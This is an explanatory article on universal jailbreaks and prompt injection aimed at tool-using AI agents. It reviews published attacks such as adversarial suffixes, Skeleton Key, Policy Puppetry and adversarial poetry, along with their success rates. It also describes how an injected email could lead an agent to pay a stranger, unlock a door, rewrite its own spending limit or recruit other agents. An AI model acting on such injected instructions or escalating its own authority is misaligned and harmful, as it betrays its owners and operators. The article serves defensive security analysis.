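# Universal jailbreaks and skeleton-key prompts against voice assistants and AI agents with real-world permissions

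## What is a universal jailbreak, and what changes when the AI can act?

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI system do what its safety training or other safeguards should prevent. Most jailbreaks are narrow, so a wording that gets a forbidden answer from one chatbot may fail on another question or another chatbot. A universal jailbreak is one reusable text (or, for a system that listens, one reusable sound) that works on most requests of a given kind, and sometimes on several models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares such texts to master keys and rates them a worse threat than one-off jailbreaks because an attacker can reuse them with little adaptation.

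Research on jailbreaks began with chatbots, where the worst outcome was a harmful answer on a screen. Companies now connect the same kind of model to payment services, door locks, email accounts and file systems, so a jailbreak can lead to lost money or an unlocked door.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In an example from *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025), "unbelievable" splits into "un", "believe" and "able". The model itself keeps no memory between replies. It works only from its context, which includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions about the model's role and conduct), the conversation so far, and the latest message. The context also includes the text of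 any web page or email the application has fetched, as well as speech, either as a transcript or, in models that accept sound, as audio tokens.

Before each reply, software joins all the messages into one long sequence and inserts special tokens into that same sequence to mark where each turn begins and whose it is. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) reproduces the template for Qwen3, a family of openly available models. One marker opens the user's turn, which contains a document followed by an instruction about it. A second marker closes that turn, and a third opens the assistant's.

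Model developers want these labels to determine which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks a few fixed rules first, then OpenAI's own system messages, the developer who builds an application, the user, and a layer of overridable defaults. Tool outputs, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) calls such an ordering an instruction hierarchy, a policy for resolving conflicts by trust. Models learn the ordering from training examples, so they tend to follow it but can fail. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

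Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers found a fix. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries stop this by ensuring that the database engine never treats the entry as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent and may never get one. He says they only predict the next token, with no internal distinction between data and instructions.

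*ASIDE* (2025) points out that an ordinary model gives a token the same initial numerical representation whether it appears in an instruction or in a document, and proposes changing this. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and finds that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in the prompts also occur in the messages, depending on how the model splits text. This overlap alone is weak evidence for his claim, because any two large bodies of English share most of their common words.

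In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained small classifiers to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifiers on text written in the style of one role but labelled as another. Style had more influence than the label. Text that sounded like a user mostly registered as user text, even when it was labelled as coming from a tool. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

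### Where refusals come from

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue nearly any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. Safety training is the part that rewards declining certain requests. The resulting tendency to decline is spread across the model's parameters rather than stored as a list of banned requests that someone could check for gaps.

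In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes two broad ways that hand-written jailbreaks get around that disposition. Some put the request in a form the model can follow but safety training did not cover. Others set one trained tendency against another, usually following the user's instructions against refusing. Many companies add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful, so a jailbreak has to get past that as well.

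### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer. In a prompt injection, somebody gets instructions to the model against the wishes of the user or the business that operates the application. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaking. Under his definitions, preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a prompt injection requires combining trusted text from the application's developer with untrusted text from someone else. A jailbreak doesn't require this combination because it targets the safety filtering built into the model.

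An injection is direct when the attacker types or speaks it to the system. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls the person who talked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1. This harmed the dealership, but selling a car is not something safety training teaches a model to refuse. An injection is indirect when the attacker hides it in material that the system will read later. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains invisible text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter has typed nothing unusual and may never learn what happened.

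The terminology is not settled. NIST calls every attack by a system's main user a "direct prompting attack", a category that includes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections. An earlier edition put jailbreaking under prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in his comment *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Jailbreaking and prompt injection are worth distinguishing because they have different victims and call for different defences, but the same text can be used in both. An email may carry a jailbreak, and NIST lists jailbreaking as an indirect injection technique.

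### How universal is universal?

Three things can vary when somebody reuses an attack: the request, the model, and the surrounding conversation, including the system prompt. That suggests a simple measure. Take a set of requests R, a set of models M and a set of contexts C, try one fixed text *t* in every combination, and count:

$$U(t) = \frac{\text{combinations of request, model and context in which } t \text{ succeeds}}{|R| \times |M| \times |C|}$$

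Suppose Text A works on 8 of 10 requests to one model and fails on four other models, while Text B works on 3 of 10 requests to each of the five. Suppose also that when the texts are moved from a bare chat window to a second context, such as a shopping application with a long system prompt, A works just as well but B stops working.

| What the tester counts | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 requests, one model, one context | 8/10 = 80% | 3/10 = 30% |
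| 10 requests, five models, one context | 8/50 = 16% | 15/50 = 30% |
| 10 requests, five models, two contexts | 16/100 = 16% | 15/100 = 15% |

The higher-scoring text changes twice, even though the wording of both texts stays the same. So a claim that a jailbreak is universal means little unless you know what the tester varied. Untested combinations can also mislead. If nobody had tried Text A on the other four models, its score in the second row could be anywhere from 8/50 to 48/50.

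The average also doesn't show which requests succeed. If Text B works for the same three requests everywhere, and all three concern forwarding mail, a company whose assistant has no access to mail can ignore it. But for a company whose assistant does little except forward mail, the success rate is close to 100%.

Published definitions mostly call a jailbreak universal if it works across many requests, with everything else held fixed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. The researchers were concerned with an amateur who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person needs a long series of correct answers and cannot recognize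 a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use. Their test had ten questions. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) restated the criterion as "a majority of target queries" and used eight questions.

The number of attacks that count as universal depends on the threshold. Against one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, 13 attacks got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, but only four did so for all eight. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also tests safeguards, uses its own threshold. An attack that works on a model other than the one it was made for is said to transfer. NIST also distinguishes "universal" from "transferable", and an attack can be either without being the other.

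Most studies report a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of tested behaviours, in which an attack succeeds. The choice of denominator can change the result greatly. If a tester tries each of ten forbidden behaviours ten times and succeeds once on each, the rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of behaviours. Studies also differ in what they count as a success. *Activation Surgery* (2026) notes that many accept any answer that is not a refusal, even a vague or useless one. Success is somewhat easier to judge with agents, because a tester can check whether the file is gone or the payment went through.

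### Three things called a skeleton key

Skeleton Key, capitalized, is a jailbreak technique that Microsoft named in 2024. In lower case, a skeleton-key prompt is any reusable prompt that someone hopes will bypass a system's safeguards in general, whether or not it does. People also use the term for something different, a secret password trained into the model. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may plant a word or phrase that later acts, in NIST's description, as a universal jailbreak.

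The difference matters to defenders. Microsoft's technique and other reusable prompts exploit unintended weaknesses that anyone with access to the model can look for. A planted phrase is put there deliberately and may do nothing until the person who knows it uses it. A model could resist every published jailbreak and still contain such a phrase.

### When text becomes action

A language model can only produce text, so other software has to carry out actions such as sending an email. In the usual arrangement, as OpenAI describes it, a system or developer message lists the available tools and describes each one and the syntax it expects. The model writes a message addressed to one of the tools, with the details filled in. This structured request is called a tool call. The software carries it out and adds the result to the context as a new message, and the model runs again. The cycle repeats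 until the model produces a message that ends its turn. A language model connected to tools in this way is an agent.

A user might ask such an agent to pay the plumber's invoice. The model calls the mail tool, and the text of the invoice enters its context. The model then writes a payment request with an amount and an account number, and the payment software executes it. The account number came from a stranger's document, and the request would be well-formed even if that number were fraudulent.

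Chatbot safety training helps little here because the text "send £400 to this account" is not dangerous in itself. Whether the request is acceptable depends on who makes it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a transfer of funds, which is routine when a manager requests it and potentially catastrophic when a stranger does. Role labels are meant to help models tell the two apart, but Ye and colleagues found in their experiments that models do this badly. Someone attacking an agent may therefore only need to sound like a person with authority, without using a jailbreak in the older sense.

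For agents, a jailbreak's breadth across models and contexts probably matters more than its breadth across requests. The would-be weapon maker whom Sharma and colleagues had in mind needs dozens of good answers, while a thief needs only one payment. A text that works on a single kind of request scores poorly on a ten-question test, but it could be worth a great deal to a thief if it works across many people's assistants, whatever model they run on and whatever else is in the context.

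The harm a successful jailbreak can do depends on what the agent can access. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Two assistants may run the same model and fall for the same prompt, but the risks are very different if one can only read a calendar and the other can spend from a bank account.

A harmful answer does damage only if a person reads it and acts on it, and that person may fail, give up or get caught before then. A tool call takes effect when the software runs it. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care before causing side effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The models receive that instruction the same way they receive their others, through training and context. An attacker who can override the others may be able to override it too, and correcting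 the model afterwards does not restore a deleted file.

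## How could one phrase move money or open a door?

Suppose a household assistant can read its owner's email, pay bills from an account holding $8,000, and control a front-door lock and a thermostat. The owner asks it to summarise the new mail. One message, from a stranger, demands payment of an overdue bill, gives an account number, and is worded like an instruction from the owner. Four things have to happen before that email costs the owner any money.

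### Four steps from an email to a payment

First, the text has to enter the model's context. The stranger doesn't need to break in, because the mail tool fetches the message and the software adds it to the same sequence of tokens as the owner's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to act, points out that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, but the inbox is also full of text from people who have no authority over the agent.

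Second, the model has to write a tool call. Developers train their models to produce only the summary, but a model could also produce a payment request. In its published guidance, Anthropic tells its Claude models to treat instructions inside an email as information, not as commands. The failure rate varies with the model and the attack. Surapani and colleagues argue that training and system prompts can't be the final check, because they make an unauthorised call less likely without ruling it out.

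The call can also be wrong when the owner did ask for the action. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a smart-home agent whose owner asked it to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The agent correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access instead.

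Third, ordinary software has to run the tool call. When the owner linked the bank account, the software stored a credential, such as a token, which it now attaches to every payment request, so the stranger doesn't need the password. The outcome depends on whether the software checks anything before it uses the credential. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two checks that developers often confuse. A capability gate determines which tools an agent has. Per-call authorisation determines whether the agent may make this payment, to this account and for this amount. Checking the call's format can't replace per-call authorisation, because a thief's account number has the same format as a plumber's.

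Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and one from the payments company Stripe. All three had capability gates by default, but none had a default check to block calls with values the operator had not authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's normal process ran a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the malicious call in advance, so the demonstration tested what the software does after a model has been fooled, but did not test how easily a model can be fooled. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and Stripe's servers may apply other checks that aren't in the public code.

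Fourth, the bank has to accept the request. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which establishes whether they may do what they are asking. The bank can authenticate the assistant because the token is genuine, but it receives only the payment request and cannot tell that a stranger's email prompted it. A smart lock that checks only whether a command comes from the owner's linked account has the same problem.

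The software in steps three and four could refuse the payment every time, however persuasive the email. If it checks only the format and the credential, the model's judgement is the only safeguard. At worst, anyone who can write into the context can then use all of the agent's authority. They still have to find wording that works on the model, and many attempts fail.

### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The company's engineers wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so they gave it a "home files license", which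 let it write to files there.

Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company kept its billing records in the compiler's directory, and one user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, even though the user did not.

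| In Hardy's story | In the household assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and the software that runs its tool calls |
| The user who named the billing file | The stranger who sent the email |
| The file name | The account number |
| The home files license | The stored payment credential |
| The operating system, which checked the compiler's permission | The bank, which checks the credential |
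| The lost billing records | The lost money |

Hardy considered several obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write in its own directory, because somebody with legitimate access might ask for that. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever anyone added one. He says the code was correct when the engineers wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler its licence. An email summariser can likewise become dangerous, without any change to its code, when somebody connects it to a bank account.

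Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposed using a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users could then give the compiler only destinations they were entitled to use. Some agent designs borrow this idea.

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between agents and the compiler that make the repair harder. A model's response is probabilistic and depends on the request's wording. Authority is spread over users, operators, software and sometimes several agents. The hostile request arrives inside a document or email, while Hardy's user made his request openly. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but may never fully fix prompt injection.

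*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let *R* be the set of permissions, written as pairs of a party and a resource. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an agent as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

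Its example is an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries, which are in a personnel database that the agent can open but the employee can't. This definition doesn't quite fit the household assistant, because the user is the owner and has permission to spend the money. To cover the email, the definition would have to replace "user" with "whoever supplied the instruction", and the software usually lacks that information.

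Ji and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed to carry out the user's request. If an agent asked to summarise the mail makes a payment, the payment counts because the summary doesn't require it. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that usually nobody has a list of the necessary actions in advance.

### Does a phrase ever create a permission?

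The assistant can pay because the owner linked the account, not because of the stranger's email. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." If the owner disconnects the payment tool, the same email can at most produce a misleading summary.

Mellafe Zuvic notes that a model with a hidden trigger planted in training and a model misled by an email can both produce the same payment request. The software has to either run or block that request, whatever led the model to write it. So a defender can work out the possible damage from the tools and credentials the model can use, without predicting the wording of the attack.

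*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that an agent infer helpful steps but "not invent new authority". A model can't give itself new authority in the bank's records, but it can act as if the owner had given it an instruction, and if the bank accepts the payment, the effect is the same. An agent's authority also seems to grow through conversation in three situations.

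Some agents can edit their own settings. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. The software added files containing each agent's operating instructions to the context on every turn, and the agent could rewrite those files during a conversation. Changing such a file alters what the model is likely to do, but not what the computer permits. These agents already had unrestricted access to the command line, so they had little further access to gain. But if a file contains a limit that other software enforces, an agent that edits the file can change its own permissions. Suppose payment software limits a household assistant to $200 a day, and reads that figure from a file the assistant can edit. If an email gets the assistant to change the figure to $8,000, the assistant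 can then spend $8,000 a day.

Saved approvals raise the same issue. A note in the assistant's memory that the owner trusts a certain payee is only more text, though it may influence the model long after the email that caused it has gone. A saved approval that software enforces has a stronger effect. The defence by Ji and colleagues can ask the user about a suspicious action, and if the user chooses to always allow that pattern, the choice becomes a new rule that takes priority from then on. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many approval requests tire people and lead them to grant broad permissions of this kind. A hostile email may trigger such a request, and a user who clicks "always allow" to dismiss it gives the agent new authority.

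In a system with several agents, one that can't perform an action itself may also be able to get another to do it. Ji and colleagues built a system with a third-party search agent and a smart-lock agent. The search agent had no tool for unlocking the door, but its hidden instructions led it to broadcast a request to the other agents, and the lock agent opened the door. The same thing happened when a benign search agent retrieved a web page containing hostile text. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar way to trigger a payment, in which an agent permitted only to summarise invoices passes a request to a finance agent without passing on that restriction.

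In all three situations, somebody had already granted the power the attacker used. The settings file was writable, the approval system accepted permanent rules, or the lock agent took requests from any other agent. The original claim still holds, but only with a broader definition of permission. Let *P* be the set of actions the agent can take now, and let *P\** be everything it could bring about by using those actions to change settings, save approvals or instruct other agents. A phrase can't take the agent beyond *P\**, but *P\** may be much larger than *P*. The assistant with the editable limit can pay out $200 a day under *P* but the whole $8,000 under *P\**, so a defender who looks only at the current settings will underestimate the risk.

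### How people talk an agent into using its authority

Conversational privilege escalation means using words alone to get an agent to exercise or expand authority that the speaker does not have. Most attempts use one or more of five methods.

| Method | What the speaker does | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed role | Pretends to be the owner, an administrator or someone else with authority | A login or account record |
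| Forged operator message | Imitates instructions from the business that runs the agent | The channel through which the message arrived |
| Invented approval | Claims that somebody has already agreed to the action | A separate record of approvals |
| Standing permission | Gets the agent to save a general approval for later | The owner's confirmation of that approval |
| Changed setting | Gets the agent to alter its own instructions, limits or tools | A configuration that the agent cannot edit |

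An attacker can succeed by claiming a false role when the agent identifies people by name instead of by account. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent accepted an impostor who used its owner's name in a new channel. Anthropic's guidance lets an operator tell Claude to trust what users say about their occupation, which could be sensible on a medical site. The same instruction would be risky for an agent that releases patient records, because anyone could get them by claiming to be a doctor.

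Attackers can forge operator messages because genuine ones don't always come at the beginning of a conversation. According to Anthropic, operators usually write in the system prompt but can also insert text into the conversation, so a model can't dismiss every later message that looks like an operator's. Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic itself. But the model has to judge such claims from context, and Ye and colleagues found that a convincing style can outweigh a message's label.

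An invented approval is harder to spot because the speaker can admit to having no authority and just report that the owner has agreed. Assistants receive many honest messages like this, such as when one family member passes on a request from another. Nobody can tell from the text alone which reports are true, but software can check them if it keeps approvals in a record that the conversation cannot alter.

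Standing permissions and changed settings last beyond the conversation. An attacker might get an approval saved, then use it weeks later in a message that contains nothing suspicious. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes memory poisoning in its list for agents and notes that it can affect behaviour long after the original interaction. The list has separate entries for abuse of identity and privileges and for forged messages between agents.

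None of these methods requires much knowledge of the victim. Nearly every agent has an owner, and many have an operator and some way of approving actions, so a single false claim of approval could fit thousands of different assistants. Such claims are probably easier to reuse than a jailbreak built around one model's quirks.

### What the household could lose

With no check outside the model, the stranger's email could cost the owner the full $8,000 in a single payment, assuming the account has no overdraft. A limit on each payment wouldn't help much on its own, because an agent can repeat a call. With a limit of $500, sixteen payments would empty the account.

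The email could also unlock the front door. The loss would then depend on who came to the house and what they found there, so it has no fixed dollar limit, and the people inside could be in danger. Using the thermostat to turn off the heating during a hard frost can burst pipes, and the cold can harm anyone inside who is old or ill.

Assessing each tool separately understates the danger. Surapani and colleagues point out that actions acceptable alone can be harmful in combination, such as reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. The household assistant can find the family's travel bookings in the inbox and also unlock the door. Inbox access may weaken the bank's protection too. If the bank emails the owner a confirmation code, the assistant can read it, so the bank's check is no longer independent of the model.

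An attacker can make a large profit even if the attack fails on most households. Suppose someone sends the same email to 10,000 households, each with the same assistant and $8,000 in the bank, and it works on 1% of them. In this invented example, the attacker empties 100 accounts and takes $800,000. A model that resists the email 99 times out of 100 would still look reliable to almost every owner.

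## Which universal jailbreaks are known, and why did one text work on many models?

The email that emptied 100 bank accounts and its 1% success rate were invented. Researchers have measured real reusable attacks since 2019, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the attack, the model and how success was counted. In the five best-known cases, the attacks produced text, some of it dangerous, but took no real-world action. The rates therefore measure how often a reusable text gets past a model's refusals, not how often it would make an agent act.

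### The first universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that would cause the same mistake whatever text they accompanied. They called these strings universal adversarial triggers, and defined the best trigger as the one that achieves

$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\, L\big(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv}; t)\big) \right]$$

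Here *f* is the model, *t* is an input from a collection *T*, and *t_adv* is the trigger. The attacker wants the output *ỹ*, and *L* gets smaller as the model gets closer to producing it. An ordinary attack minimizes *L* for one input, while a universal attack minimizes its average over all of *T*, so the attacker can reuse the trigger on new inputs.

The models were small, and most did a single job. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and adding three words cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Others judged whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where it does follow, adding any one of five words cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2%. This happened on all three models tested, including one the researchers had not used to find the words.

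Transfer between models was already uneven, however. In a question-answering test, an attack counted as a success only if the model gave the exact false answer the researchers had chosen. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on its original model but 4.2% of the time on another. A trigger for "why" questions succeeded more often on that other model (49.7%) than on its original one (31.6%).

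Wallace and colleagues also found a trigger that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text whatever the user had written. They developed the trigger on a version with 117 million parameters, and it also worked on one with 345 million. OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse requests, so the trigger had no safeguard to overcome and was not a jailbreak.

The researchers pointed out that once one person finds a trigger, anyone can use it without access to the model's internals. They also suggested that an attacker could alter a web page to affect the answers of a search engine or home assistant. In their own tests, the triggers changed labels, answers and generated text on research models, so no commercial service needed repair.

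### The adversarial suffixes of 2023

By 2023 companies were training their chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to look for an adversarial suffix, a string that would defeat this training when added to the end of a request. They wanted one suffix that would work for many requests and on several open models at once (models whose parameters anyone can download and inspect).

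They used 25 harmful requests and four open models (two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco). Then they tested the resulting jailbreaks with 388 other requests on five commercial models whose internals they could not see.

| Closed model | Request alone | With one suffix | With at least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
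| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The middle column is the fairest measure of a universal text, because the last column counts a success if any of several strings works on a request. The middle column still overstates the attack's success on PaLM 2, Google's model, because the researchers took eight answers to every request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The paper's introduction also gives a rate of "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, far above any rate in the table for GPT-4.

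Before publishing, Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic what they had found. They expected their example strings to stop working, but doubted that the companies could fix the underlying weakness. A company can block a particular string once it knows about it, but the same search can produce others. The suffixes only made models produce text, but the researchers warned that the risks would grow as developers built systems that act autonomously.

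### Two hand-written skeleton keys

A search like this yields strings that mostly look like nonsense. The next two cases are prompts that people wrote in ordinary language.

Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* appeared on 26 June 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft details threat from new AI jailbreaking method*. In a Skeleton Key attack, the user persuades the model over several turns to keep its rules but add an exception, so that it attaches a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. The user can then ask for forbidden things without disguising each request.

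Microsoft tested the technique in April and May 2024 and reported that it worked on seven models:

- Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta)
- Gemini Pro (Google)
- GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o (OpenAI)
- Mistral Large (Mistral)
- Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic)
- Command R Plus (Cohere)

The tasks covered subjects such as explosives, bioweapons and self-harm. Microsoft reported that all seven models complied fully, but did not give the number of tasks or a success rate.

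GPT-4 resisted unless the tester put the request in the system message, which developers working directly with the model can write but users of most applications can't. Microsoft took this resistance as a sign that GPT-4's separation of system messages from user messages was working. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o complied even when the request was in an ordinary user message.

Microsoft told the other companies about the attack before publishing, updated its Copilot assistants, and added detection of the attack to Prompt Shields, its input filter. It advised customers to filter both inputs and outputs and to monitor for abuse with a separate system, which it said hostile instructions in the conversation would not influence.

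The post describes any jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model can do, given the user's credentials, and what it is willing to do. Microsoft added that Skeleton Key does not by itself let an attacker read another user's data or take control of the system. Microsoft's tests produced text, and a jailbroken chatbot can do little else. The household assistant, if jailbroken, could also move money from the bank account or unlock the front door. Microsoft's analysis assumes that the attacker is a legitimate user of the model, so it does not cover the stranger who emails the assistant.

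On 24 April 2025, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues at HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, published *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*. They claimed even wider reach, saying that one prompt could defeat every leading model. The prompt they described combines role-play with what they call a policy technique, which became known as Policy Puppetry.

HiddenLayer listed models from eight developers, including GPT-4.5, o1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, along with Microsoft's Copilot. It said the technique also overcame the instruction hierarchy. The results were harmful text and leaked system prompts. A leaked system prompt can help someone plan an attack on an agent, but leaking it only involves producing text.

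A list of affected models is weaker evidence than a success rate, since one successful attempt can put a model on the list. Five days later, *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), also from HiddenLayer, changed "all" major models to "nearly all". It dropped GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini from the OpenAI models it named, although this may only be a shorter list of examples. None of the developers appears to have published a response.

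### Requests in verse

The poetry experiments measured how often each model gave unsafe answers, which neither of those announcements reports. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 25 models from nine companies. Researchers at Italy's Icaro Lab wrote 20 poems by hand, each containing one harmful request. Overall, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano to none.

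Each poem contains a single request, so the 62% measures how well the poems work across models, not whether any one poem can unlock many requests. The most successful poems, about code injection and password cracking, worked on 21 of the 25 models. The least successful, about psychological abuse, worked on six.

In a second, larger experiment, the researchers took 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, and had a language model turn each one into verse using the same standard instruction. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse.

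| Company | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Qwen | 6.32% | 62.20% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |

In this experiment the attacker reuses a style, turning each request into a different poem, so the method is universal even though no single text works for every request. This makes the attack harder to block than a fixed suffix, because a developer can't blocklist every possible poem.

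The researchers wrote that the effect held for every model, but their table shows that Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60% when the requests became verse. Within the GPT-5 family, smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers than larger ones. The researchers suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem. If so, their good scores come partly from poor comprehension, and a later small model that reads better could lose that protection.

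Three open models judged whether the answers were unsafe, and people checked a sample. The researchers call their rates a probable lower bound because they judged conservatively, but they also cite evidence that models used as judges tend to exaggerate harm. The increase in unsafe answers from prose to verse is probably more reliable than either rate alone, because the same judges marked both sets. Each test used a single message and the companies' default settings, with no additional filters. The models had no tools, so the poems, too, produced only text.

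### Why one text can serve many requests

DW's *Are poets the new hackers?* notes that it isn't entirely clear why the poems work. One widely cited account, from Wei and colleagues (2023), gives two causes. Helpfulness competes with refusal, and the model understands some text that its safety training did not cover. Both causes also appear in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* and match the two routes in NIST's taxonomy.

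Skeleton Key fits the first cause well. It presents compliance as a way of following the rules, and every commercial assistant has to be good at following rules given in conversation. The poems fit the second cause, if safety training consists mostly of requests in prose. Neither cause depends on the subject of the request, and both apply to any company that trains its models in the usual way. The two causes would explain why one approach works on many models, but they are too general to predict which prompt will work on which model.

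A more specific explanation concerns the beginning of the answer. Qi and colleagues found that current safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens a model produces. The chance of a harmful answer that begins by agreeing is

$$P(\text{agreeing opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{agreeing opening})$$

Suppose safety training cuts the chance that a model starts its reply to a harmful request by agreeing to 1%, but leaves a 90% chance that it gives a harmful answer once it has agreed. The model then gives a harmful answer this way 0.9% of the time, so it looks safe. If added text raises the chance of an agreeing opening to 80%, that figure rises to 72%, even though the second probability is still 90%. Agreeing openings are similar whatever the request, so text that produces one for a question about explosives may well produce one for a question about fraud.

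Zou and colleagues designed their suffixes to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Simply asking the model to begin that way worked far less often, succeeding on 5.7% of requests to GPT-3.5, 13.1% to GPT-4, and none to the two Claude models or PaLM 2. The suffixes must therefore have some effect beyond that of a plain instruction.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined the internals of small open models to study how these suffixes work. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Google's Gemma 2 2B, each using a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Suffixes found by the same search method can therefore differ widely in how universal they are.

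Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the last role markers before the answer. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the sequence made them fail only occasionally.

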